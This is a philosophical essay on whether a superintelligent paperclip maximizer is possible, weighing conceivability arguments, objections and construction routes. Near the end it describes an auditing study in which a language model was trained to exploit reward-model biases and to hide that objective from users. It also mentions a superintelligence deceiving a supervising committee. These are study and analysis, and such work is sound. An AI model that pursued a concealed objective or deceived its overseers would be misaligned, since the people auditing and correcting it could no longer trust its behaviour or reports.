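1. "There is a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to maximize paperclips" is ideally, primarily and positively conceivable.
2. If so, it is primarily possible.
3. If it is primarily possible, it is secondarily possible, because its terms apply to the same things whether we treat an imagined world as our own or as an alternative.
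4. So such an agent is metaphysically possible.

The Russellian monist's loophole doesn't apply here, since the statement doesn't mention microphysics. Premise 3 depends on whether "superintelligent" and "final goal" are functional terms, which, like "clock", apply to anything that does a certain job. If we discovered that every clock on Earth contained quartz, we would not conclude that a clock without quartz was impossible.

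Bostrom's "intelligence" seems to be a functional term, because a machine that in every circumstance had the skill he means would be intelligent, not merely look it. "Final goal" is also a functional term on the causal-role view of goals and on Dennett's and Stalnaker's views.

| Term | If the imagined world is our own, it applies to | If the imagined world is an alternative to ours, it applies to | Do the readings coincide? |
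|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" | Whatever clear, drinkable liquid fills the lakes | Only H2O | No |
| "Conscious" | Whatever has experiences | Whatever has experiences | Yes |
| "Superintelligent", in Bostrom's sense | Whatever predicts and plans far better than people | The same | Yes |
| "Final goal", on a functional view | Whatever plays the role of a goal | The same | Yes |
| "Intelligence", as a name for a process in human brains | Whatever process underlies human planning | Only the process that actually does so | No |

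The last row shows how someone might resist premise 3. They could use "intelligence" the way Kripke thinks we use "water", to refer to whatever process in the human brain turns out to be responsible for planning. A machine that planned by a different process would then only resemble an intelligent one, however well it planned. This changes how we should describe the imagined world, but it does not make it impossible. The machine would still outplan everyone and turn the planet into paperclips, just as XYZ would quench our thirst.

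In one respect, though, the argument is weaker than Chalmers' own. He supports premise 1 of the zombie argument by arguing that physical concepts concern only structure and dynamics, whereas the concept of consciousness does not, so we should not expect reasoning to find a contradiction between them. "Superintelligent" and "final goal" do not differ in this way. If both are functional terms, an undiscovered proof linking them is easier to imagine than a proof linking particles to pain. So the functional reading makes the move from ideal conceivability to possibility safer, but leaves us less sure that the agent is ideally conceivable.

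### If having a goal requires consciousness

If Searle or the hedonic theorists are right that nothing can want paperclips without being conscious, premise 3 still holds. Chalmers follows Kripke in holding that anything that feels like consciousness is consciousness, whereas a liquid can look like water without being water. If that is right, a conscious craving for paperclips is the same thing under both readings.

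Premise 2 becomes harder for a materialist to accept, because the single-agent statement is now partly about consciousness. A materialist who believes in strong necessities may hold that a conscious silicon chip is conceivable but exists in no possible world. Such a materialist would have to distrust any inference from "We can conceive of a silicon machine that longs for paperclips" to "There could be one".

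But the single-agent statement doesn't mention silicon. It is impossible only if no physical system could combine superb reasoning with an exclusive conscious desire for paperclips. Human brains already combine conscious desires with considerable intelligence, and some people's desires are quite narrow. This is evidence, independent of any thesis about conceivability, that the combination is possible, although nobody has a desire as exclusive as the agent's or anything like its intelligence.

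The materialist can also drop the word "goal" and consider a machine with only what Chalmers calls quasi-desires. The statement "There is a machine that plans far better than any human and always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips" does not refer to consciousness. A materialist who distrusts conceivability only where consciousness is concerned can therefore apply the positive thesis to it.

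### A strong necessity about intelligence

A critic who grants that Bostrom's agent is ideally conceivable but denies that it is possible needs a strong necessity about intelligence. The natural candidate is "Every superintelligent agent has moral final goals." Suppose this is true in every possible world, although no reasoning could reveal it. A perfect reasoner could then imagine the agent in any amount of detail without finding a contradiction, even though the agent could not exist. Universalist moral internalism implies something similar, but as an a priori truth, which would make the agent inconceivable.

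A dim machine that does nothing but make paperclips is plainly possible. We can imagine improving its predictions and its search for plans a little at a time. If the critic is right, there is a level of ability beyond which no machine in any possible world, whatever its materials and the laws of nature, could improve without acquiring moral goals. A full description of the machine would not explain why. If it did, an ideal reasoner could work out the explanation from the description, and the necessity would not be a strong one.

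Neither Kripke nor Loar helps the critic explain such a limit. Even if "superintelligent" worked like "water", there would still be a possible world with a machine that plans just as well and wants only paperclips. Loar's special concepts apply only to experience. The critic might instead appeal to God. If a God who exists in every possible world always gives moral goals to powerful minds, the critic's statement is a necessary truth. If it is also true that no reasoning can prove this God exists, the statement is a strong necessity.

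The critic could also claim that the laws of nature hold in every possible world. Chalmers distinguishes two versions of this view. On the milder version, associated with Sydney Shoemaker, nothing that obeyed different laws would count as mass, but another world could contain something else, "schmass", that did obey them. This version is compatible with the positive thesis. On the extreme version there are no such worlds, so nothing is possible unless the actual laws permit it. The laws would then be strong necessities, and the possibility of Bostrom's agent would depend on the physics of our universe.

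Chalmers sees no good reason to accept the extreme version, and treats his thesis as a reason to reject it. He avoids circularity by sketching an independent argument for the thesis, which starts from what we use possible worlds for. A physicist who compares several hypotheses about the laws of nature is thinking about coherent alternatives, at most one of which is actual. To make sense of her reasoning, we need a possible world for each coherent hypothesis, even if we believe that only the actual laws could have held.

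Chalmers argues that this large collection of worlds lets us explain everything we need to about possibility, including Kripke's examples, by considering each world either as our own or as an alternative. Believers in strong necessities have to add a second, smaller collection of the worlds that are *really* possible, and nothing obvious is left for it to explain. They also leave unexplained why conceivability should be any guide to possibility. Chalmers asks why, if possibility has nothing to do with what we can coherently conceive, there should not be just one possible world, or 37.

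This argument from economy persuades only those who agree that the smaller collection serves no purpose. An opponent may insist that we already understand the question of what could really have existed, as distinct from what we can coherently describe. Chalmers doubts that ordinary speakers have any such notion, apart from what the laws of nature allow. His argument at least puts the burden on the critic. Someone who says that a paperclip maximizer is coherent in every detail but still could not exist should be able to say what would prevent it.

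### The twilight zone

The negative thesis faces further difficulties, because there may be statements that can be neither ruled out nor coherently imagined. Chalmers calls the class of such statements, which may be empty, the twilight zone. If it contains an impossible statement, negative conceivability does not entail possibility, although the positive thesis could still be true.

A statement may be positively conceivable even if we can't imagine what it describes. Chalmers gives the example of creatures whose experience of colour varies along twelve dimensions. We can't rule them out, and we can't imagine what their experience would be like, but presumably a creature with richer experience could imagine it. Similarly, we can't imagine the paperclip maximizer's reasoning in detail, but a more intelligent thinker might be able to, and then the single-agent statement would be positively conceivable.

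Chalmers considers two sources of statements that really would belong to the twilight zone. The first is the idea that the world has features no possible thinker could conceive of. It may be impossible to rule out "There are inconceivable features of the world", but nobody could imagine a particular situation that verifies it. The second is truths that reasoning cannot derive even from a complete description of how things are. Some philosophers hold, for example, that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and that nobody could discover it even in principle. If they are right and a man with a certain number of hairs is bald, then "A man with that many hairs is not bald" is impossible, but reasoning cannot rule it out. The statement is not positively conceivable either, because imagining a man with that many hairs does not reveal whether he is bald.

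Moral claims may be like this. Some philosophers hold that two people could agree on all the natural facts, reason perfectly, understand their moral words, and still disagree about whether eating animals is bad. Some of them also hold that one of the two must be right. If so, the complete natural facts are negatively conceivable both with "Eating animals is bad" and with its denial, but at most one of these combinations is possible. Neither is positively conceivable, because the two people imagine exactly the same animals, farms and dinners. Chalmers thinks there are good arguments against this view of morality, but if the view is true, the negative thesis is false.

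It matters for the paperclip maximizer only if the description of the agent contains a moral claim. Some critics build a grasp of what is worth doing into the word "intelligent". For them, the relevant statement is "There is an agent that plans superbly, grasps what is worth pursuing, and pursues only paperclips." Whether this is true of any situation depends partly on whether paperclips are worth pursuing. On the view that Chalmers describes, even the best reasoner might be unable to settle that question from a complete natural description of the agent. Both the statement and its denial would then be negatively conceivable, so finding no contradiction in the statement would not show that the agent is possible. This problem does not arise for the single-agent statement in Bostrom's sense, because its truth depends only on facts about planning and goals.

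Chalmers is most confident that there are no strong necessities, reasonably confident that a complete description leaves no truths undecidable, and unsure whether the twilight zone contains statements about inconceivable features. If a person argues that a paperclip maximizer is possible only on the grounds that they have found no contradiction in the idea, their argument depends on the negative thesis, and so on matters about which Chalmers is less certain. If they can also coherently imagine the agent in a situation, they need only the positive thesis.

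### General doubts about conceivability arguments

Steffensen (2015), in *Conceivability and the Epistemology of Modality*, divides the main objections to conceivability arguments into two families. The Standard Objection is that some conceivable things are impossible, as Kripke's cases seem to show. The Uselessness Objection, which resembles the complaint that Decker discusses, is that thinkers cannot establish that their conception of something is free of confusion. Steffensen interprets an exchange from 1641 as an example of the second objection. Descartes claimed that he could clearly conceive of his mind without his body. Antoine Arnauld answered that someone might clearly conceive of a right-angled triangle and still doubt Pythagoras' theorem, although no such triangle could violate it. Steffensen argues that Descartes never answered Arnauld satisfactorily.

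Van Inwagen's scepticism about cases such as transparent iron is closest to the Uselessness Objection. He could accept the positive thesis and still deny that anyone knows zombies to be ideally conceivable, and the same doubt applies to a mind that reasons far better than any human. In reply to a similar objection, Chalmers says that imperfect thinkers can know some facts about ideal conceivability, such as that "0 = 1" is not ideally conceivable and that "Someone exists" is. But these cases are very easy, so they do not show how far such knowledge extends. The paperclip maximizer is more remote from ordinary experience than a table two feet from its actual place. Whether it is as remote as a disembodied soul depends on how much one thinks we can learn about it from existing planners and chess programs.

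Yablo objects to Chalmers' theses themselves, using the idea of a God who exists necessarily if he exists at all. It seems conceivable that such a God exists and also conceivable that he does not. By the theses, both are possible. But in S5, a standard logic of possibility and necessity, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. So if it is possible that God exists necessarily, he does exist necessarily, and it is not possible that he does not exist. The theses therefore lead to a contradiction.

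A sceptic about artificial agents can copy this argument. It seems conceivable that, necessarily, no superintelligent agent pursues only paperclips. If that is possible, S5 implies that such an agent is impossible. This argument looks as good as the one for the agent's possibility, but it reaches the opposite conclusion.

Chalmers answers that conceiving of a necessary God is much harder than it seems. It requires conceiving both that God exists in this world and that no possible world lacks him, although a godless world is coherent. That amounts to conceiving that the link between conceivability and possibility fails. Chalmers believes that the link is an a priori truth, although not an obvious one, so its failure is at best prima facie negatively conceivable. The same applies to the sceptic's copy if a paperclip maximizer is ideally conceivable, because conceiving that it is nevertheless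 impossible would require conceiving that a strong necessity rules it out. If the maximizer is not ideally conceivable, the sceptic was right, but because the agent involves a contradiction, not because of the argument from S5.

Chalmers mentions a more modest reply, which is to restrict the theses to statements about what a world contains, excluding claims about what is possible or necessary. He considers this defensible but prefers the unrestricted theses. The argument for the single-agent statement would survive the restriction, since that statement is only that there is an agent of a certain kind. The general statement is that there *could* be an agent for more or less any goal, so the restricted theses would not cover it. Someone who adopted them could not conclude that the general statement was possible just because it was conceivable, and would have to argue from the individual agents.

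Mizrahi and Morrow, in *Does Conceivability Entail Metaphysical Possibility?*, argue that the positive thesis is self-defeating. Like Yablo, they use a deity. Theirs is perfect, has its attributes necessarily, and controls every event. Everything that happens in its world happens necessarily, so no other world is possible. If we can conceive of this deity, the positive thesis implies that it is possible. But then it is possible that nothing could have been otherwise, and by S5 the positive thesis is false.

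They anticipate the reply that the thesis does not cover claims about all possible worlds. They answer that to say their deity could exist is only to say that some possible world fits a description. But according to that description, the deity has its attributes *necessarily*, which is a claim about other worlds. Someone who imagines a deity in full control of one world has not thereby imagined that it has those attributes necessarily, and Chalmers' answer to Yablo seems to apply here too.

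Their other argument is about beings with a systematic defect in their judgments of possibility. Even after ideal reflection, these beings agree that a particular object could have been made of a different substance when it could not. Mizrahi and Morrow conclude that the beings can conceive of impossible worlds. They argue that if we object that the beings only think they are conceiving, the thesis becomes a tautology, because nothing impossible will ever count as conceived. The thesis can avoid both outcomes, because Chalmers defines better reasoning without mentioning possibility. A mistake in the beings' reasoning would therefore show that they had not ideally conceived of anything, and the thesis would remain substantial. Their example also concerns what an actual object could have been made of. Like the composition of water, this is a matter of secondary conceivability, whereas the positive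 thesis is about primary conceivability.

A defender might claim only that conceivability is good evidence of possibility. Mizrahi and Morrow argue that this weaker view requires brute metaphysical laws, which make some coherent worlds impossible for no further reason, since otherwise everything truly conceivable would be possible. But if there are such laws, we cannot tell how many coherent worlds they exclude. Perhaps it is a brute fact that Thomas Dewey, who lost the American election of 1948, could not have become president. We could not then say that a conceivable agent was even probably possible.

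If this reasoning is good, it casts doubt on many possibilities besides zombies and paperclip maximizers. Most people are more confident that Dewey could have won than of any principle about brute laws, and they can reasonably take this as a sign that such laws, if there are any, do not exclude much. A person can also doubt that Bostrom's agent is possible without appealing to brute laws, since they may accept the positive thesis but be unsure whether their own conception of the agent is coherent.

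Allen and Cumpa argue in *The Necessity of Conceivability* that conceivability can guarantee possibility only if whatever is conceivable in one possible world is conceivable in all of them. But conceiving is a psychological process, and Chalmers holds that causal processes work as they do only contingently. If he exempts conceiving from this view, the exemption is ad hoc, and if he gives up the view, physical processes may produce consciousness necessarily and the zombie argument fails.

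A defender can reply that ideal conceivability depends on whether a justification could be defeated, not on how anyone's brain works. A proof that 17 is prime is sound in every possible world, even if the brains that follow it obey different laws in each. If this reply fails, the objection threatens the positive thesis for paperclip maximizers as well as for zombies. The outcome in which causal processes are necessary does less damage to the claim that a paperclip maximizer is possible. It would mean that a given arrangement of matter always has the same effects, perhaps including consciousness, but that alone would not prevent some arrangement from planning superbly and making only paperclips.

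## Metaphysical possibility and what could actually be built

Even if every objection to the positive thesis fails, the thesis says only that conceivability implies metaphysical possibility. Chalmers finds it "very implausible" that conceivability guarantees natural possibility, which is possibility under the actual laws of nature. An object that travels at a billion metres per second is conceivable and may exist in some possible world, but our laws forbid it.

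The laws of nature might also rule out Bostrom's agent, and imagining the agent would not reveal this. A real machine has limited matter and energy, and its parts cannot exchange signals faster than light. Suppose that any machine that reasoned superbly and cared only about paperclips would need more computing steps than all the matter in the galaxy could carry out before the stars burned out. The agent would then exist in some possible worlds whose laws allow more computation, but it could not exist in ours.

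People could build only a small part of what the laws of nature allow. A cathedral with a billion hand-carved angels is naturally possible, but no city will ever finish one. People could easily build other things, such as a piano with its keys in random order, but hardly anyone does. A claim about superintelligent machines with strange goals may be that they are naturally possible, that people could build them, or that people are likely to build them, and these different claims often go by the same name.

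### What Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Armstrong claim

Bostrom makes the most modest claim, asserting only logical possibility in his footnote. Logical possibility is easier to establish than metaphysical possibility. "Water is not H2O" breaks no law of logic, but if Kripke is right, it could not have been true. A critic could therefore accept the footnote and still deny that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is metaphysically possible. Bostrom also warns that a chosen goal might be hard to install even for engineers who already knew how to build the intelligence.

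Bostrom argues that knowing how a real superintelligence came about can help us predict what it would want. If its designers were able to give it a stable goal, we can predict that it will have the goal they chose. If they made it by copying a human brain in software, it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Even if neither applies, we can expect it to seek whatever is useful for almost any goal, such as its own survival.

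Yudkowsky describes his thesis as a claim about which designs are possible, not about whether any researcher would want to build a machine that makes paperclips. But he wants it to hold for real machines. His story about aliens who pay for paperclips is about people with actual human brains, under the actual laws of nature. He infers from what those people could do that some possible agent could do the same because it wanted paperclips, which is the weak form of his thesis.

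The strong form claims that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make them at least as well as one that was paid to. To refute this, a critic has to find a handicap that affects only the machine that wants paperclips. For example, perhaps it could keep its goal only if a blind spot stopped it from noticing that the goal was pointless, and the same blind spot made it worse at planning.

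Armstrong separates the question of whether superintelligent agents with arbitrary goals can exist in theory from whether people could build them, supposing that people can build AI at all. He says his arguments do not "prove" the thesis for agents we could build, though they make it more likely. For those agents, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's possible final goals extremely little.

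None of the three uses Chalmers' terms, so the middle column of this table is an interpretation.

| Claim | Kind of possibility | Support it needs beyond conceiving of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The single-agent statement could be true | Metaphysical | The positive thesis, and a conception that no better reasoning would defeat |
| Bostrom: more or less any goal can accompany more or less any level of intelligence | Logical | A reason that covers goals in general, such as his point about search |
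| Yudkowsky's weak form: some possible design pursues paperclips effectively | Natural, given how he argues for it | Evidence that a real machine could run the design |
| Yudkowsky's strong form: such a design needs no extra complication | Natural, with a claim about difficulty | Evidence that wanting paperclips costs an agent no ability |
| Armstrong: people who could build AI could give it almost any goal | Practical | Methods of construction that do not narrow the range of goals |
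| A superintelligence that people build will probably have an inhuman goal | A claim about likelihood | Evidence about developers, training methods and competition |

### From theory to construction

Armstrong begins with machines of roughly human ability. Human goals already vary enormously, and his examples include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. If people can build a human-level AI, he thinks they can give it any goal that some human has had, if only by copying that person's brain in software. They could then push the goals further, for instance by rewarding a saintly machine for ever more saintly behaviour. They could also build an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate one agent's plans, even after that agent has died.

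To get an agent that wants paperclips, he imagines taking a charity worker obsessed with saving the lives of people she never meets, and replacing "saving lives" in her motivation with "maximising the number of paperclips". He admits that this is more speculative. A sceptic about Bostrom's agent would also resist this step, because nobody knows whether her intelligence would survive the change.

Another of Armstrong's methods relies on the fact that people will do almost anything with a gun to their head. He proposes a single system that contains both the gunman and the victim. A simple component measures progress towards some goal, such as the number of paperclips made, and punishes a much cleverer component when progress is poor. From outside, this system might look just like a paperclip maximizer. But the clever component wants only to avoid punishment and would disable the simple one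 if it could, so on a strict reading of "final goal", no part of the system has making paperclips as its final goal. Armstrong replies that if the clever component were at all like a human, it would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes side with their captors.

He considers the thesis most vulnerable when it comes to superhuman machines, because the process that produces them might not be able to reach every goal. He calls one possibility Convergence, in which all the superintelligences that people design end up with one of a small set of goals. The weaker possibility, Incompleteness, is that none of them could have goals from certain large classes.

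He argues against Convergence that designers who want a machine to have a certain goal will do everything they can to keep that goal from changing. Convergence requires almost all of them to fail, even if they see the problem coming. He also thinks the idea owes some of its appeal to its wording. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but not that all "superefficient algorithms" would perform the same task. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He concedes that the argument is weaker against Incompleteness, which is all a critic needs to establish to contradict the thesis.

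Armstrong's most interesting argument about superhuman machines concerns an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone could connect an oracle to a human-level AI that wants paperclips. The AI would ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, and choose the one that produced the most paperclips. Armstrong counts the pair as a single superintelligent AI with that goal. Anyone who denies his thesis must therefore deny that people could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence needs to predict the consequences of its own actions.

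The pair may be less impressive than he suggests. An AI of human ability would ask only about plans it had thought of, and it might never think of most of the best ones. If the oracle also proposed the plans, it would be doing most of the agent's planning, and a sceptic could ask why it would plan with the aim of making paperclips.

A critic can also accept that oracles are possible but doubt that people could build one in time for it to matter. Suppose the only workable way to reach superintelligence is to copy the brains of very clever people and let the copies improve themselves, while every general-purpose oracle stays below human level until a superintelligence can help. The first superintelligences would then start with broadly human motives. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer would still be naturally possible, and somebody might build one later, but the methods available to us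 would not lead there directly.

Armstrong also describes a committee of human-level AIs, all devoted to paperclips, that supervises a superintelligence and checks everything it does. He accepts that this fails against a machine clever enough to deceive any committee, so it applies only to moderately superintelligent ones.

### Arguing for one claim and using another

Critics of the orthogonality thesis often complain that its defenders argue for the claim at the top of the table and then use the one at the bottom. According to these critics, a defender who is challenged claims only that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible, which few people would deny, but later cites the same thesis as a reason to expect that the machines people build will have terrible goals.

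The word "orthogonal" makes it easier to confuse what is possible with what is likely, because statisticians use it for uncorrelated variables. Bostrom's graph, with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, shows which combinations are possible, not how often each one occurs, but it can look like a chart of data in which the two have turned out to be unrelated. If we then imagine drawing a superintelligence at random from the whole graph, a goal that suits human beings seems vanishingly unlikely, since almost all possible goals are of no use to us. Nobody builds machines by drawing them at random, however, so the graph tells us very little about which goals they will have.

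The texts leave some room for the stronger reading. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have" could mean that few combinations are impossible, or that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence, which is a much bolder claim. Most intelligent systems could tend towards certain goals even if no combination were impossible. Bostrom's remark that an AI with simple goals would be easier to create than one with human-like values is a claim of the second kind, and his argument about search does not support it.

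One reply is that the possibility claim is useful on its own, because some people believe that a sufficiently intelligent machine is bound to be good. Yudkowsky says he discusses the thesis because two practical conclusions depend on it: that people can build a nice AI, and that if they try and fail, the AI will not decide to be nice on its own. Armstrong likewise says that its relevance for designers is only as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. These conclusions do not show how likely failure is. Defenders who think failure is likely usually give further reasons, such as the difficulty of writing down what people value, which a critic has to answer separately.

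It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a paperclip maximizer could not exist after showing only that no sane company would build one.

### Competition between agents

Some recent critics grant that the paperclip maximizer is possible but argue that it would not last. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a forum post, points out that an AI that didn't make paperclips would save the resources needed to make them, and expects it to displace rivals that do in time. On this view, giving an AI an initial goal is like balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stand for a long while, but a slight disturbance will eventually topple it, and it will never right itself.

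*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives a more detailed version of this argument. To remain a paperclip maximizer, a machine would have to preserve its concept of a paperclip through large changes in its understanding of physics. It would have to keep wanting paperclips after discovering that the goal was an accident of its training, and refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptable. It would also have to hold off rivals that pursued power and intelligence directly. The paper treats these demands as a disadvantage that a machine that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have.

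The post also uses human history as evidence. As our abilities grew, our evolved drives stopped being tied to their original objects. An urge to explore the next valley eventually led to maps of the cosmic microwave background, and we built the Large Hadron Collider, which does nothing to help us store calories. The writer infers that an intelligence changes its goals as it grows. But human drives were vague and numerous, and people did not evolve to protect any of them from change, so it is unclear how far this evidence applies to a machine that has one precise goal and is trying to keep it.

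Defenders answer that this is no objection to either form of Yudkowsky's thesis, because he was asking what someone could design. They accept that some goals are more likely than others to emerge from competition. The post uses "strong orthogonality" to mean that arbitrary goals remain plausible outcomes of real training and competition, which is a different claim from Yudkowsky's strong form.

The tax would count against Yudkowsky's strong form only if it fell on a machine that wanted paperclips and not on one that made them for pay. Most of it falls on both. A superintelligence working for the aliens would also have to recognize paperclips after its theory of physics had changed, to know what they would pay for. The part that might fall on the maximizer alone is the difficulty of keeping its goal while it rebuilds itself, which Yudkowsky agrees would count against his thesis.

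It is also unclear whether competition favors intelligence. Ants have been very successful without much of it. If small programs could replicate using few resources and copy useful tricks from one another, a swarm of simple, quickly changing agents might defeat a few highly intelligent ones. A paperclip maximizer might then lose, and so might a machine that valued intelligence for its own sake.

A machine with a foolish goal may also need to beat its rivals only once. If it gained control of everything before they caught up, no competitor would be left to displace it. The post calls this "the real crux" and answers that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself, police its own copies and anticipate threats, all of which demand great intelligence. But these demands only give the ruler reasons to be intelligent. A paperclip maximizer that foresaw them would work to become as intelligent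 as they required, because its paperclips depended on it.

### Whether a single goal is physically affordable

In August 2026, Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raised an objection that concerns the laws of nature more directly. It argues that a machine devoted to a single measure of success could not cope with the real world because it would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. There are 10^2000 ways to write a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Even a computer made of every particle in the universe could not examine all these possibilities. AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

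On his account, organisms avoid it because their many values act as filters. An animal notices dangers and opportunities and ignores most of what surrounds it. A paperclip maximizer without such filters would have to consider everything that might get in its way, including hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and sunspots, then every remedy for each, and how the remedies might interfere with one another.

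If Heylighen is right, Bostrom's agent is naturally impossible. It would still be metaphysically possible, since there could be a world whose laws allowed unlimited computation. Careful imagining would not reveal this obstacle, because the idea of the agent contains no contradiction.

But a chess program, to use Heylighen's own example, does not examine 10^88 sequences. It looks some way ahead, judges the resulting positions by rules of thumb, and ignores most of the alternatives. These rules of thumb are filters of the kind Heylighen describes, and they all serve the single aim of winning. A paperclip maximizer could similarly ignore nesting birds until they threatened a factory, because attending to every bird would mean making fewer paperclips. Heylighen's calculation shows that no machine can find the *best* plan by checking every plan, whether it wants to help people or make paperclips,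 but Bostrom's agent only needs to plan much better than we do.

Heylighen can answer that rules of thumb for chess do not carry over to the rest of life. He thinks a generally intelligent agent needs many partly conflicting values that limit one another, and that an obsession with one goal would confine a machine to a narrow niche. No existing program is a counterexample, since the programs that most purely pursue one goal have worked in narrow fields. But there is no obvious reason why an agent could not keep a large, varied stock of rules of thumb, revise them constantly, and judge them all by a single standard.

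He also argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, because they learn to continue text that people have written and so pick up human values along with human knowledge. He says there is zero probability that such a model, asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, would propose using human flesh as raw material. Even if he is right, this concerns only one way of making a machine, and Yudkowsky's thesis requires only that some design exist for each goal. Developers also keep training language models after they have learned from text, which can give a model an objective that ordinary writing would never have suggested.

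### What existing minds show

This kind of training can show that something is possible without anyone having to imagine it, because whatever is actual is possible. If a chemist made transparent iron, nobody would need to ask whether van Inwagen's Nobel Prize scene was coherent. A real example also shows that the thing is possible under the actual laws of nature and that somebody can make it, which conceiving of it does not show.

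In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a language model an odd objective, which was to seek high scores from reward models even when this made its answers worse. Reward models are programs that score answers by predicting how much people will like them, and developers commonly use them to train language models. The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal its objective when a user asked about it.

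The resulting model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. It also exploited biases that it had met only in the documents, since the researchers had held them back from the second stage of training. It behaved as if it combined an aim (high scores) with information about how to achieve it, which is much of what we look for when we attribute a goal. Its use of the held-back biases counts against the idea that it had simply learned a list of bad habits.

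The researchers then asked four teams, none of whom knew the objective, to investigate the model. Three discovered it. The fourth team did not; it could talk to the model but could not examine its internal workings or its training data. Someone who only observes a machine from outside, as we did with the paperclip factory, can easily miss its objective.

People can train a system that writes fluently and answers questions on most subjects to pursue an aim that hardly any human has ever had, such as putting chocolate in everything. Such a system is an exception to Heylighen's expectation that a model will follow the values in human writing, since good cooks do not cook that way. The experiment also supports Armstrong's claim that people who can build a capable system have some freedom in choosing its goals.

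The model was not a small-scale version of Bostrom's agent. Seeking high scores was not its only aim, because it was still a chatbot that mostly did what users asked. On a strict view of goals, such as Searle's, it may have had no aims at all. Seeking high scores is also a modest departure for a system that developers already train by scoring its answers, so the model is a poor sample for judging the general statement.

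The larger gap is that the model was far less capable than the agent Bostrom's readers imagine, and it did not redesign itself or reflect for years on whether high scores were worth having. People who doubt that Bostrom's agent is possible expect the trouble to start once an agent has these abilities. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion and had no other aim, falls short of Bostrom's agent in the same way, as do people with consuming hobbies.

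Researchers could narrow the gap by repeating the experiment with increasingly capable models. This would test a prediction in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which would count it as evidence for the other side if more capable models kept the literal targets of their training through large changes in how they understood the world. If strange objectives became steadily harder to install as models improved, or wore off sooner, we would have reason to suspect a link between intelligence and goals that nobody has yet found by reasoning. If they stayed as easy to install, Yudkowsky's strong form would become more plausible. But the series would always end at the most capable model anyone had built, and a critic could still hold that the limit lay just beyond it.
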